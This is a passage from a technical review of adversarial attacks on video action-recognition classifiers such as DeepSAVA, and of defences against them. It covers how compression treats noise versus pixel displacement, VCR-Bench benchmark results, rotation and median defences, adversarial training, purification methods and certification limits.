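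Hu and Shi (*Adversarial Zoom Lens*, 2022) fooled neural networks by zooming a real lens in and out, without altering the filmed objects. They first tested the idea on digitally enlarged images. Zooming the lens is the closest physical counterpart to scaling, but the attacker must control the lens.

One physical attack on action classifiers uses lighting. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* changes the colour of each frame uniformly, which viewers can mistake for changing light. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes how a Wi-Fi-controlled colour LED bulb reproduces this in a real scene. The survey found no other physical attack on action recognition. It gives the bulb a 93% success rate, but the original paper reports the same figure for a pattern that works across videos, so the survey's figure may come from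 digital tests.

The flickering attack uses only three parameters per frame, one for each colour. A camera attack that combines a rotation, a zoom and two shifts would use four, so it may have enough parameters to succeed. It would be harder to find a path that a real camera can follow and that works on scenes the attacker has not seen.

### Does the altered frame look like camera shake?

Mu and colleagues argue that viewers are used to a few unstable frames from filming and transmission. Viewers might well therefore dismiss a brief wobble, and the displacement does not have to match real camera movement to pass as one. However, nobody has tested how often viewers notice DeepSAVA's altered frame.

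A program could probably tell DeepSAVA's distortions from real camera shake. When a camera shakes, the background moves in a consistent pattern, the movement usually continues over neighbouring frames, and fast movement adds blur. DeepSAVA can move nearby pixels in different directions and leave the next frame untouched. The claim that its distortions are realistic would be much stronger if, after subtracting the closest matching camera movement, the remaining movement were no larger than in real shaky footage.

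Yi and colleagues note that when part of a video stream is lost in transmission, the damage can spread to later frames, because a decoder builds many frames from earlier ones. A single altered frame between clean ones is therefore a poor imitation of a transmission error.

### How compression treats noise and displacement

According to Mu and colleagues, frames altered only by noise may stop fooling the classifier after the video is compressed and decoded. They state that DeepSAVA's frames can still fool it because compression preserves displacement well. They report no success rates after compression and don't name the codec or compression setting.

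The proposed mechanism is plausible. A codec such as H.264 usually predicts each block of a frame from a neighbouring frame and stores only the difference. It represents this difference as a set of patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a coefficient for its strength. It then quantises the coefficients, dividing each by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. Any coefficient smaller than about half a step becomes zero, so the detail it represented is lost.

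A simplified example uses one row of four pixels with the values 20, 20, 230 and 230. The scene is still, so the difference from the previous frame contains only the attack. The codec represents this difference as a weighted sum of four patterns, the finest of which alternates between plus and minus. To calculate the coefficient of that pattern, the codec adds the four changes with alternating signs and divides by 2. If the attack adds noise of +3, −3, +3 and −3, the coefficient is 6. The codec then divides the coefficient by a step size, here 16, and rounds the result to zero, which removes the noise.

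| Attack on the row | Changes in pixel value | Largest coefficient | Changes after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 3 | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 6 | None |
| Noise of 8 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 16 | +8, −8, +8, −8 |
| Edge moved by 0.05 pixels | 0, +10.5, 0, 0 | 5.25 | None |
| Edge moved by 0.3 pixels | 0, +63, 0, 0 | 31.5 | 0, +64, 0, 0 |

The 0.3-pixel displacement survives almost intact because it changes a pixel by 63 steps. The 0.05-pixel displacement vanishes, while the stronger noise survives. With a step of 64, even the 0.3-pixel displacement would disappear. Whether an attack survives depends on how strongly it changes the picture's patterns, not on whether it moves pixels or adds noise. Displacement has an advantage at high-contrast edges, where a small movement causes a large change.

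Codecs are also designed to handle movement. H.264 can describe a shifted block with a motion vector, accurate to a quarter of a pixel, that points to the matching content in another frame. This works well when the whole picture shifts, as in real camera shake, but less well for DeepSAVA, which can move pixels within one block in different directions.

Losing the noise may weaken DeepSAVA even if the displacement survives. Against I3D, displacement alone succeeded much less often than displacement and noise combined on the same frame. The displacement left over from a combined attack might do even worse, because the attack optimised it to work with the noise.

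### Measurements on compressed videos

Research on deepfake detectors, which classify videos as real or fake, has addressed compression more directly. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) describes a noise attack designed to survive compression. It applies several random transformations t to each image x and minimises the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(Z_{\text{fake}}(t_i(x))-Z_{\text{real}}(t_i(x)),\,0\bigr)$$

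where Z is the detector's score for a label before the softmax. Suppose "fake" leads by 2 in one of four transformed copies and by 1 in another, while "real" leads in the remaining two. The loss is then (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. It reaches zero only when "fake" no longer leads in any copy, so the optimisation favours noise that doesn't depend on fragile detail.

*Adversarial Deepfakes* reports that compression and resizing are known to remove adversarial noise from images, and Mu and colleagues likewise state that noise may stop working after compression. But an attacker can allow for compression when optimising the noise, so a comparison with displacement should include noise designed to survive compression. The deepfake attack targets detectors with only two labels and does not move pixels, so it doesn't show whether noise or displacement survives compression better against action classifiers.

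Any test on action classifiers also has to account for the errors that compression alone causes. Yi and colleagues compressed clean videos with H.265, the successor to H.264, at five levels of severity. In the mode that holds quality constant instead of file size, I3D's average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.8%, so it misclassified at least 14% of the videos it had labelled correctly before compression. Schiappa and colleagues found a much larger effect on UCF101, where compression with the older MPEG-2 codec lowered a pre-trained I3D's accuracy by 34 percentage points.

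A fair test of DeepSAVA's claim would start with videos that the classifier still labels correctly after ordinary compression. It would then make three versions of each video, one with noise, one with displacement and one with both, match them for visible distortion, and compress them at several settings. Mu and colleagues have posted demonstration videos on YouTube, which re-encodes uploads, but they don't report whether the re-encoded copies still fool a classifier.

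## Newer classifiers and defences

DeepSAVA targeted older classifiers such as I3D, from 2017. VCR-Bench, which Plinskiy and colleagues are due to present at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026, includes 14 attacks, 10 defences and 30 classifiers, some of them much newer. The published tests use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos and give attack results for 19 of the classifiers.

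In these tests, noise from repeated gradient-sign steps (I-FGSM) had a 93.0% success rate, compared with 9.6% for the displacement attack stAdv. In DeepSAVA's ablation, however, displacement alone had outperformed noise alone on all three classifiers.

### Are newer classifiers harder to fool?

The table shows eight of the 19 classifiers. The success rate is an average over all the attacks run on each one.

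| Classifier | Year | Accuracy before attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 2016 | 67.8% | 58.4% |
| R(2+1)D | 2018 | 47.0% | 76.9% |
| TSM | 2019 | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| TimeSformer | 2021 | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| ONE-PEACE | 2023 | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 2023 | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| UniFormerV2 | 2023 | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| TAdaFormer | 2023 | 80.0% | 49.5% |

Newer and more accurate classifiers were not generally harder to fool. Across all 19 classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and attack success rate was only about −0.15. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate, but attacks fooled it more often than they fooled TSN, which is seven years older.

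Attacks on TAdaFormer had the lowest success rate. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that the way it adapts to changes over time makes it harder to manipulate. However, these attacks used an average of 18.9 iterations, close to the limit of 20 for white-box attacks, so many may have reached the limit before they could succeed. With a higher limit, TAdaFormer's advantage over the other classifiers could be smaller.

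These averages also depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. In its defence tests, five of the seven attacks succeeded on 87% to 93% of videos and the other two on less than 13%, so an average of about 65% is not close to the success rate of any single attack.

### Why displacement did so badly

The gap between 93.0% and 9.6% doesn't contradict DeepSAVA's ablation, because the two experiments set very different limits.

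The noise in VCR-Bench could be much stronger than in DeepSAVA's fixed-norm tests. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour frame has a Euclidean length of about 12, and these lengths add up to about 195 over a 16-frame clip. In the DeepSAVA tests, the total for the whole video was at most 4. Those tests also altered only one frame, whereas VCR-Bench states no limit on how many frames can be altered.

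Being able to alter more frames should have helped stAdv too, so something else must have held it back. There are several possible causes:

- The limit of 8/255 may also have applied to stAdv.
- Twenty iterations may be too few. I-FGSM can use its whole noise budget in eight steps of 1/255, but a displacement field may need many more steps to build up a useful shift. DeepSAVA's ablation allowed 100.
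- stAdv penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels, and DeepSAVA does not.

The penalty is summed over all pixels, so it could matter more in larger frames. For a 1-degree rotation, it is about 69 in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 3,500 in a frame of 224 by 224. With the weight of 0.05 that Xiao and colleagues used, the weighted penalty grows from 3.5 to about 174. The rest of the loss, the gap between two class scores, doesn't grow with frame size, so an attack that kept the original weight would avoid most large movements. The VCR-Bench paper doesn't state the weight it used.

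Plinskiy and colleagues describe the attacks as targeted, which could also make it harder for stAdv to succeed, but their figures suggest that they counted any wrong label as a success. After I-FGSM, classifiers still labelled 5.2% of all videos correctly. If these videos are the 7% of attacks that failed, the accuracy before the attack was 5.2 / 0.07, or about 74%. The same calculation for stAdv gives 74%. If only one chosen label had counted, some videos would have been labelled wrongly without counting as successes, and the two results would probably differ.

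VCR-Bench has no attack that combines noise with displacement, so it can't show whether DeepSAVA's approach works on newer classifiers. It includes a black-box attack, GradEst, for which it cites the Geo-TRAP paper. The VCR-Bench paper doesn't say whether GradEst shifts and scales the noise as Geo-TRAP does, and its tables don't list GradEst's results separately.

### Transforming the video before classifying it

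The simplest defences change every video before it reaches the classifier. VCR-Bench reports results for six of them. The Korhonen attack in the table is a noise attack that researchers first designed against programs that rate image quality.

| Defence | Success, I-FGSM | Success, Korhonen | Success, stAdv | Accuracy without attack (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 74% |
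| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 24.5% | 3.9% | 74% |
| Flip | 92.6% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 49.1% | 8.6% | 68% |
| Rotate | 79.4% | 16.8% | 7.7% | 69% |
| Shuffle the frames | 92.8% | 66.3% | 8.8% | 74% |
| Median over time | 94.6% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 70% |

The last column comes from dividing the accuracy after stAdv by the share of attacks that failed, as in the calculation above.

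Rotation was the best of the six defences against both noise attacks, but I-FGSM still succeeded on 79.4% of videos. Rotation also caused errors of its own. It lowered stAdv's success rate from 9.6% to 7.7%, but the share of all videos labelled correctly after the attack fell from 67.0% to 63.5%. Cropping and resizing caused almost no such errors and raised that share to 71.4%.

The median over time replaces each pixel with the middle value from neighbouring frames. It did nothing against noise attacks here, probably because they altered many frames in a row. It might work much better against an attack on a single frame. Suppose a pixel has the values 120, 180 and 122 in three consecutive frames, and the attacker altered only the middle one. The median is 122, so the altered value disappears. DeepSAVA usually alters one frame, so the median is an obvious defence to test against it. An attacker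 could respond by altering two neighbouring frames. The median also damages clean video wherever something moves quickly.

### Why rotation breaks some noise

Attack noise works because its signs match those of the classifier's weights at each pixel. If the weights along a row of pixels alternate between +1 and −1, noise of +8, −8, +8, −8 adds 32 to the classifier's weighted sum. If a transformation moves the row by one pixel, every +8 lands on a negative weight and every −8 on a positive one, so the noise subtracts 32 instead. If the row moves by half a pixel, bilinear interpolation averages each +8 with a neighbouring −8, which cancels the noise.

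Even a small rotation disturbs such a pattern. A 1-degree rotation moves any pixel that lies more than 29 pixels from the centre by at least half a pixel. In a 224-by-224 frame, those pixels make up about 95% of the picture.

Coarser noise keeps more of its effect after a small shift. If the positive and negative values form stripes 8 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift gives only an eighth of the pixels the wrong sign. That eighth cancels another eighth, so the noise keeps 75% of its effect. This may be why the same rotation nearly defeated the Korhonen attack but not I-FGSM, though Plinskiy and colleagues did not compare how coarse the two attacks' noise is.

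Cropping and resizing can disrupt displacement in the same way. Resizing recalculates the pixel values along every edge, so it can blur away the subpixel shifts an attacker placed there.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that always rotates the video by the same angle offers little protection against an attacker with access to the system, who can treat the rotation and the classifier as one model. Bilinear interpolation lets the gradient pass back through the rotation, so the attacker can optimise the noise to line up with the classifier's weights after the rotation.

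A random rotation is harder to plan for because the attacker doesn't know the angle. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many possible rotations, much as they average over transformed copies to help noise transfer. This favours noise that works at most angles but is usually weaker at any single angle than noise made for that angle alone.

A black-box attacker may not need to know about the defence. If the attacker queries the whole protected system, the scores it returns already include the defence's effect. Random transformations make these scores less reliable, so the attack needs more queries.

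Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a defence can look much stronger than it is if it works only against attackers who ignore it. They say they let attacks take the defence into account when its gradient can be calculated or approximated, but their defence table doesn't mark which results meet this condition. The 16.8% for rotation against the Korhonen attack might therefore rise if the attacker planned for the rotation.

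### Training on the worst rotation

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the video. During training, developers look for a harmful version of each example and teach the network to label it correctly. If w stands for the network's weights and T for the permitted changes, the aim is

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_T L\bigl(f_w(T(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr)$$

where y is the correct label. The inner part looks for the worst change to each example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

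For rotations and translations, the inner search is difficult because gradients often lead to a poor local maximum. A full grid search for every training image would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 training as a compromise:

1. Draw ten random rotations and translations of the image.
2. Run the network on all ten.
3. Train on the version with the highest loss.

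This takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because the network processes ten versions but updates its weights for only one.

Another tested defence, voting, needs no new training. The program makes several copies of the image, randomly rotating each by up to 15 degrees and shifting it by up to 5% of the image size. It then classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Voting works only if most angles near the attacker's chosen angle are safe. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of getting the correct label, a majority of five copies is correct about 94% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful transformations, but for a significant minority, at least a fifth of the transformations tested fooled the classifier.

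The table shows the results on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 24 pixels.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random transformation | Worst transformation | Worst transformation, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random rotations and translations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | up to 56% |

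Training on random transformations lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 percentage points and barely helped against the worst transformation. Worst-of-10 training helped far more and did not lower accuracy on unaltered images. The best network with voting reached 56% accuracy against the worst transformation, compared with 34% for the best network trained on random transformations without voting.

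Voting can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.4% with voting, because the network classifies rotated copies poorly. After worst-of-10 training, voting slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images and raised it by 8 to 10 points against the worst transformation.

The protection depends on small details of training. Accuracy dropped significantly when Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners of rotated images with black during training and with mirrored content during testing, or the reverse. Training with both kinds of filling mostly solved the problem.

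These results are for photographs. Worst-of-10 training should also be possible for video if every frame gets the same rotation, since it needs only ten versions of each clip. It would prepare a classifier for a tilted camera, but not necessarily for DeepSAVA, which can bend one object in one frame without moving anything else.

### Training on DeepSAVA's changes

Mu and colleagues claim in their 2024 journal paper that training on the kinds of changes DeepSAVA makes produces more robust video classifiers than standard adversarial training. The standard method uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which generates noise in repeated gradient-sign steps and keeps it within a set limit. Mu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, covers the same line of work and gives detailed results for two training methods.

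The simpler method is to make DeepSAVA videos in advance and add them to the training set. Mu trained CNN+LSTM networks on 8,000 unaltered videos and up to 3,000 altered ones. For comparison, she trained other networks with the same number of extra unaltered videos.

| Extra videos | DeepSAVA success, extra videos unaltered | DeepSAVA success, extra videos altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 64.4% |
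| 1,500 | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| 3,000 | 63.1% | 58.9% |

The largest improvement is about 4 percentage points. Doubling the number of altered videos from 1,500 to 3,000 added almost nothing, although making them takes a lot of computation.

The other method makes altered videos during training, and the alterations include displacement and noise. Mu tested it on 200 UCF101 videos, with attacks on only the first frame of each. In the table, "noise attack" means the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues.

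| Classifier | Training | Accuracy | DeepSAVA success | Noise attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Ordinary | 89.1% | 80.2% | 47.2% |
| I3D | PGD | 88.2% | 78.5% | 46.2% |
| I3D | Combined | 87.5% | 77.3% | 42.3% |
| CNN+LSTM | Ordinary | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| CNN+LSTM | PGD | 69.0% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| CNN+LSTM | Combined | 68.0% | 47.9% | 46.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 65.1% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
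| Inception-v3 | PGD | 64.5% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Combined | 64.0% | 37.6% | 25.3% |

Combined training gave the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, as the journal paper claims, but the classifiers remained easy to fool. DeepSAVA still succeeded on 77.3% of videos against I3D with combined training, 1.2 percentage points lower than with PGD training, or about two videos out of 200. The gain was clear only for the CNN+LSTM, where combined training lowered the success rate by 5 points compared with PGD training and 8 compared with ordinary training.

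The test also left out the search for the best frame, DeepSAVA's most effective feature against I3D. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiments, because the ordinary I3D used here was far easier to fool by attacking the first frame (80.2% versus 47.6%).

The small gains may be due to how the method creates its training examples. Mu's printed algorithm draws the displacement field and the noise at random once and never optimises them. It uses the gradient only for an ordinary gradient-sign change to the pixel values. If the code follows this algorithm, the network trains on random displacement with optimised noise added, whereas the DeepSAVA attack optimises both.

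One example in the thesis also suggests that saliency maps can be a poor guide for defenders who want to protect only the most important frames. Mu used gradients to make saliency maps for Inception-v3, highlighting the pixels that most affect its output. In a clip of a girl playing the flute, many frames had no highlighted pixels, yet altering one of those frames was more likely to change the label than altering a highlighted one.

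### Training for attacks of different sizes and types

A network trained for one noise budget may fail against another. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, propose three ways to vary the training:

- Adaptive training draws the budget at random from a distribution that changes as training continues.
- Curriculum training starts with a small budget and increases it.
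- Generative training adds a second network that learns to remove the noise.

They report that all three make classifiers more robust to several types of attack on UCF101. However, a network needs displaced examples in training to learn about displacement, and varying the budget alone doesn't provide them. Even networks trained on both types remain somewhat vulnerable to a combined attack, as Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with photographs showed.

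### Removing the attack from the video

Purification tries to turn an attacked video back into something close to the original before classification. It leaves the classifier unchanged. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, introduced SecVID, which processes each frame in three steps:

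1. A CNN converts the frame into four times as many channels, with most values at or near zero.
2. The program replaces each set of features with the closest of 1,024 typical ones, which it has learned from clean training videos.
3. A second CNN rebuilds the frame from these typical features.

Like rounding, the replacement step removes most small changes but enlarges a few. Suppose there are just two typical values, 40 and 56. If an attack changes a value from 41 to 44, both the clean and attacked values become 40, so the change disappears. But if an attack changes a value from 47 to 49, it crosses the midpoint and becomes 56 instead of 40.

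Song and colleagues tested SecVID on videos that fooled the unprotected classifier. The table shows how many videos from untargeted Geo-TRAP attacks got their correct label back.

| Defence | C3D, UCF101 | C3D, HMDB51 | I3D, UCF101 | I3D, HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rotating | 25.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 23.2% | 32.1% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| Adversarial training | 64.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
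| DiffPure | 63.2% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| SecVID | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 88.8% |

SecVID restored the correct label in 83% to 100% of targeted Geo-TRAP attacks. It lowered I3D's accuracy on clean UCF101 videos from 87.6% to 85.2%, and C3D's from 78.3% to 73.7%. C3D took 13.7 milliseconds per video with SecVID, 6.2 without it, and 458 with DiffPure, an older purification method for images.

Cropping and rotating videos worked very badly as defences against Geo-TRAP, partly because they also lowered accuracy on clean videos, to 58.4% for I3D on UCF101. Geo-TRAP's noise may also be hard to disrupt this way if it is coarse.

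The sample sizes are a reason for caution. Song and colleagues list 76 untargeted Geo-TRAP videos for C3D on UCF101, but they report a rate of 87.5% in some additional tests on this set, which is impossible with 76 videos. Those tests must have used a different number of videos, and they don't explain why.

A more serious problem is that the attacker in the main test did not adapt to the defence. Geo-TRAP needs only a system's scores, so an attacker could run it against SecVID and the classifier together, but Song and colleagues did not report this test. To attack SecVID itself, they covered 5% of each frame with a square of random noise, and SecVID restored the label in 72% to 89% of cases. An attack that optimised its changes against the whole system would be a much harder test.

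The SecVID paper tested no attack that moves pixels, and it describes an attack as the original video plus a limited amount of noise. SecVID learns to reproduce clean video, and a slightly bent edge can look just like an edge in a clean video. It may therefore remove DeepSAVA's noise but keep its displacement of pixels, although rounding could erase very small shifts.

*VideoPure* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic video in many small steps. The defence applies these steps to the attacked clip and adjusts the intermediate results to remove the attacker's noise while keeping the frames consistent with one another. It then classifies several intermediate versions and combines the predictions by vote. The paper reports better overall protection than other purification methods, including against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in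 mind. VCR-Bench includes VideoPure but doesn't list it in its published defence table.

Keeping frames consistent might help against DeepSAVA, since one displaced frame doesn't fit smoothly between its neighbours. This would need direct testing, because it isn't obvious how a method for removing noise could identify which of two slightly different outlines is the original.

### Guarantees against every small change

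A defence that passes all these tests may still fail against a new attack. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no change to a video within a given limit can alter its label.

Randomised smoothing is one of the few methods that work for large networks. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct label wins with probability p, then no change with a Euclidean length below

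$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 and a p of 0.99, R is about 0.58.

This limit is far smaller than the changes the attacks make. A change of 8/255 in every value of a C3D clip has a length of about 24. The rotation of the Einstein photograph had a mean squared error of 590, which would correspond to a length of about 37 in a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The guarantee would cover neither change. In tests by Song and colleagues, smoothing also reduced I3D's accuracy on clean UCF101 videos from 87.6% to 53.8%.

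For rotation, randomising the angle makes more sense than randomising the pixel values. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the classifier picks the correct label with a probability of 0.9, the same formula gives a limit of about 12.8 degrees. The method can handle zooms similarly by randomising the logarithm of the scale, since the scale factors of successive zooms multiply.

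The proof assumes that two rotations in a row equal a single larger one. This is only approximately true of real images, because each rotation interpolates the pixel values and cuts off the corners. A valid guarantee has to allow for these errors. The guarantee covers only rotation, so it doesn't apply if an attacker adds noise or bends one object.

Researchers have extended certification to video by calculating how much the optical flow between frames can change before the label might change. This limit describes displacement more closely than a limit on pixel values does, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation or scaling. No published guarantee for a video classifier seems to cover either, and DeepSAVA's combination of free displacement and noise would be even harder to certify against. The two certification methods in Mu's thesis apply to 3D point clouds and to groups of cooperating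 agents, not to video.

### Multimodal models

Some of the classifiers in VCR-Bench learn from text as well as video, but this did not make them clearly safer. Attacks succeeded on 72.4% of videos for ActionCLIP, above the average for all 19 classifiers, and on 60.7% for ONE-PEACE, below the average.

General-purpose multimodal models, which can describe a video or answer questions about it, may also be vulnerable. Researchers reported in 2025 that noise made with openly available models can mislead commercial ones whose weights the attacker can't see. There is less evidence on spatial changes. Some tests of how well video-language models handle tampering rotate, drop, mask, replace or repeat parts of a video. These tests don't search for the smallest harmful rotation or optimise a displacement field, and no such attack on video seems to have been tried against a commercial model.
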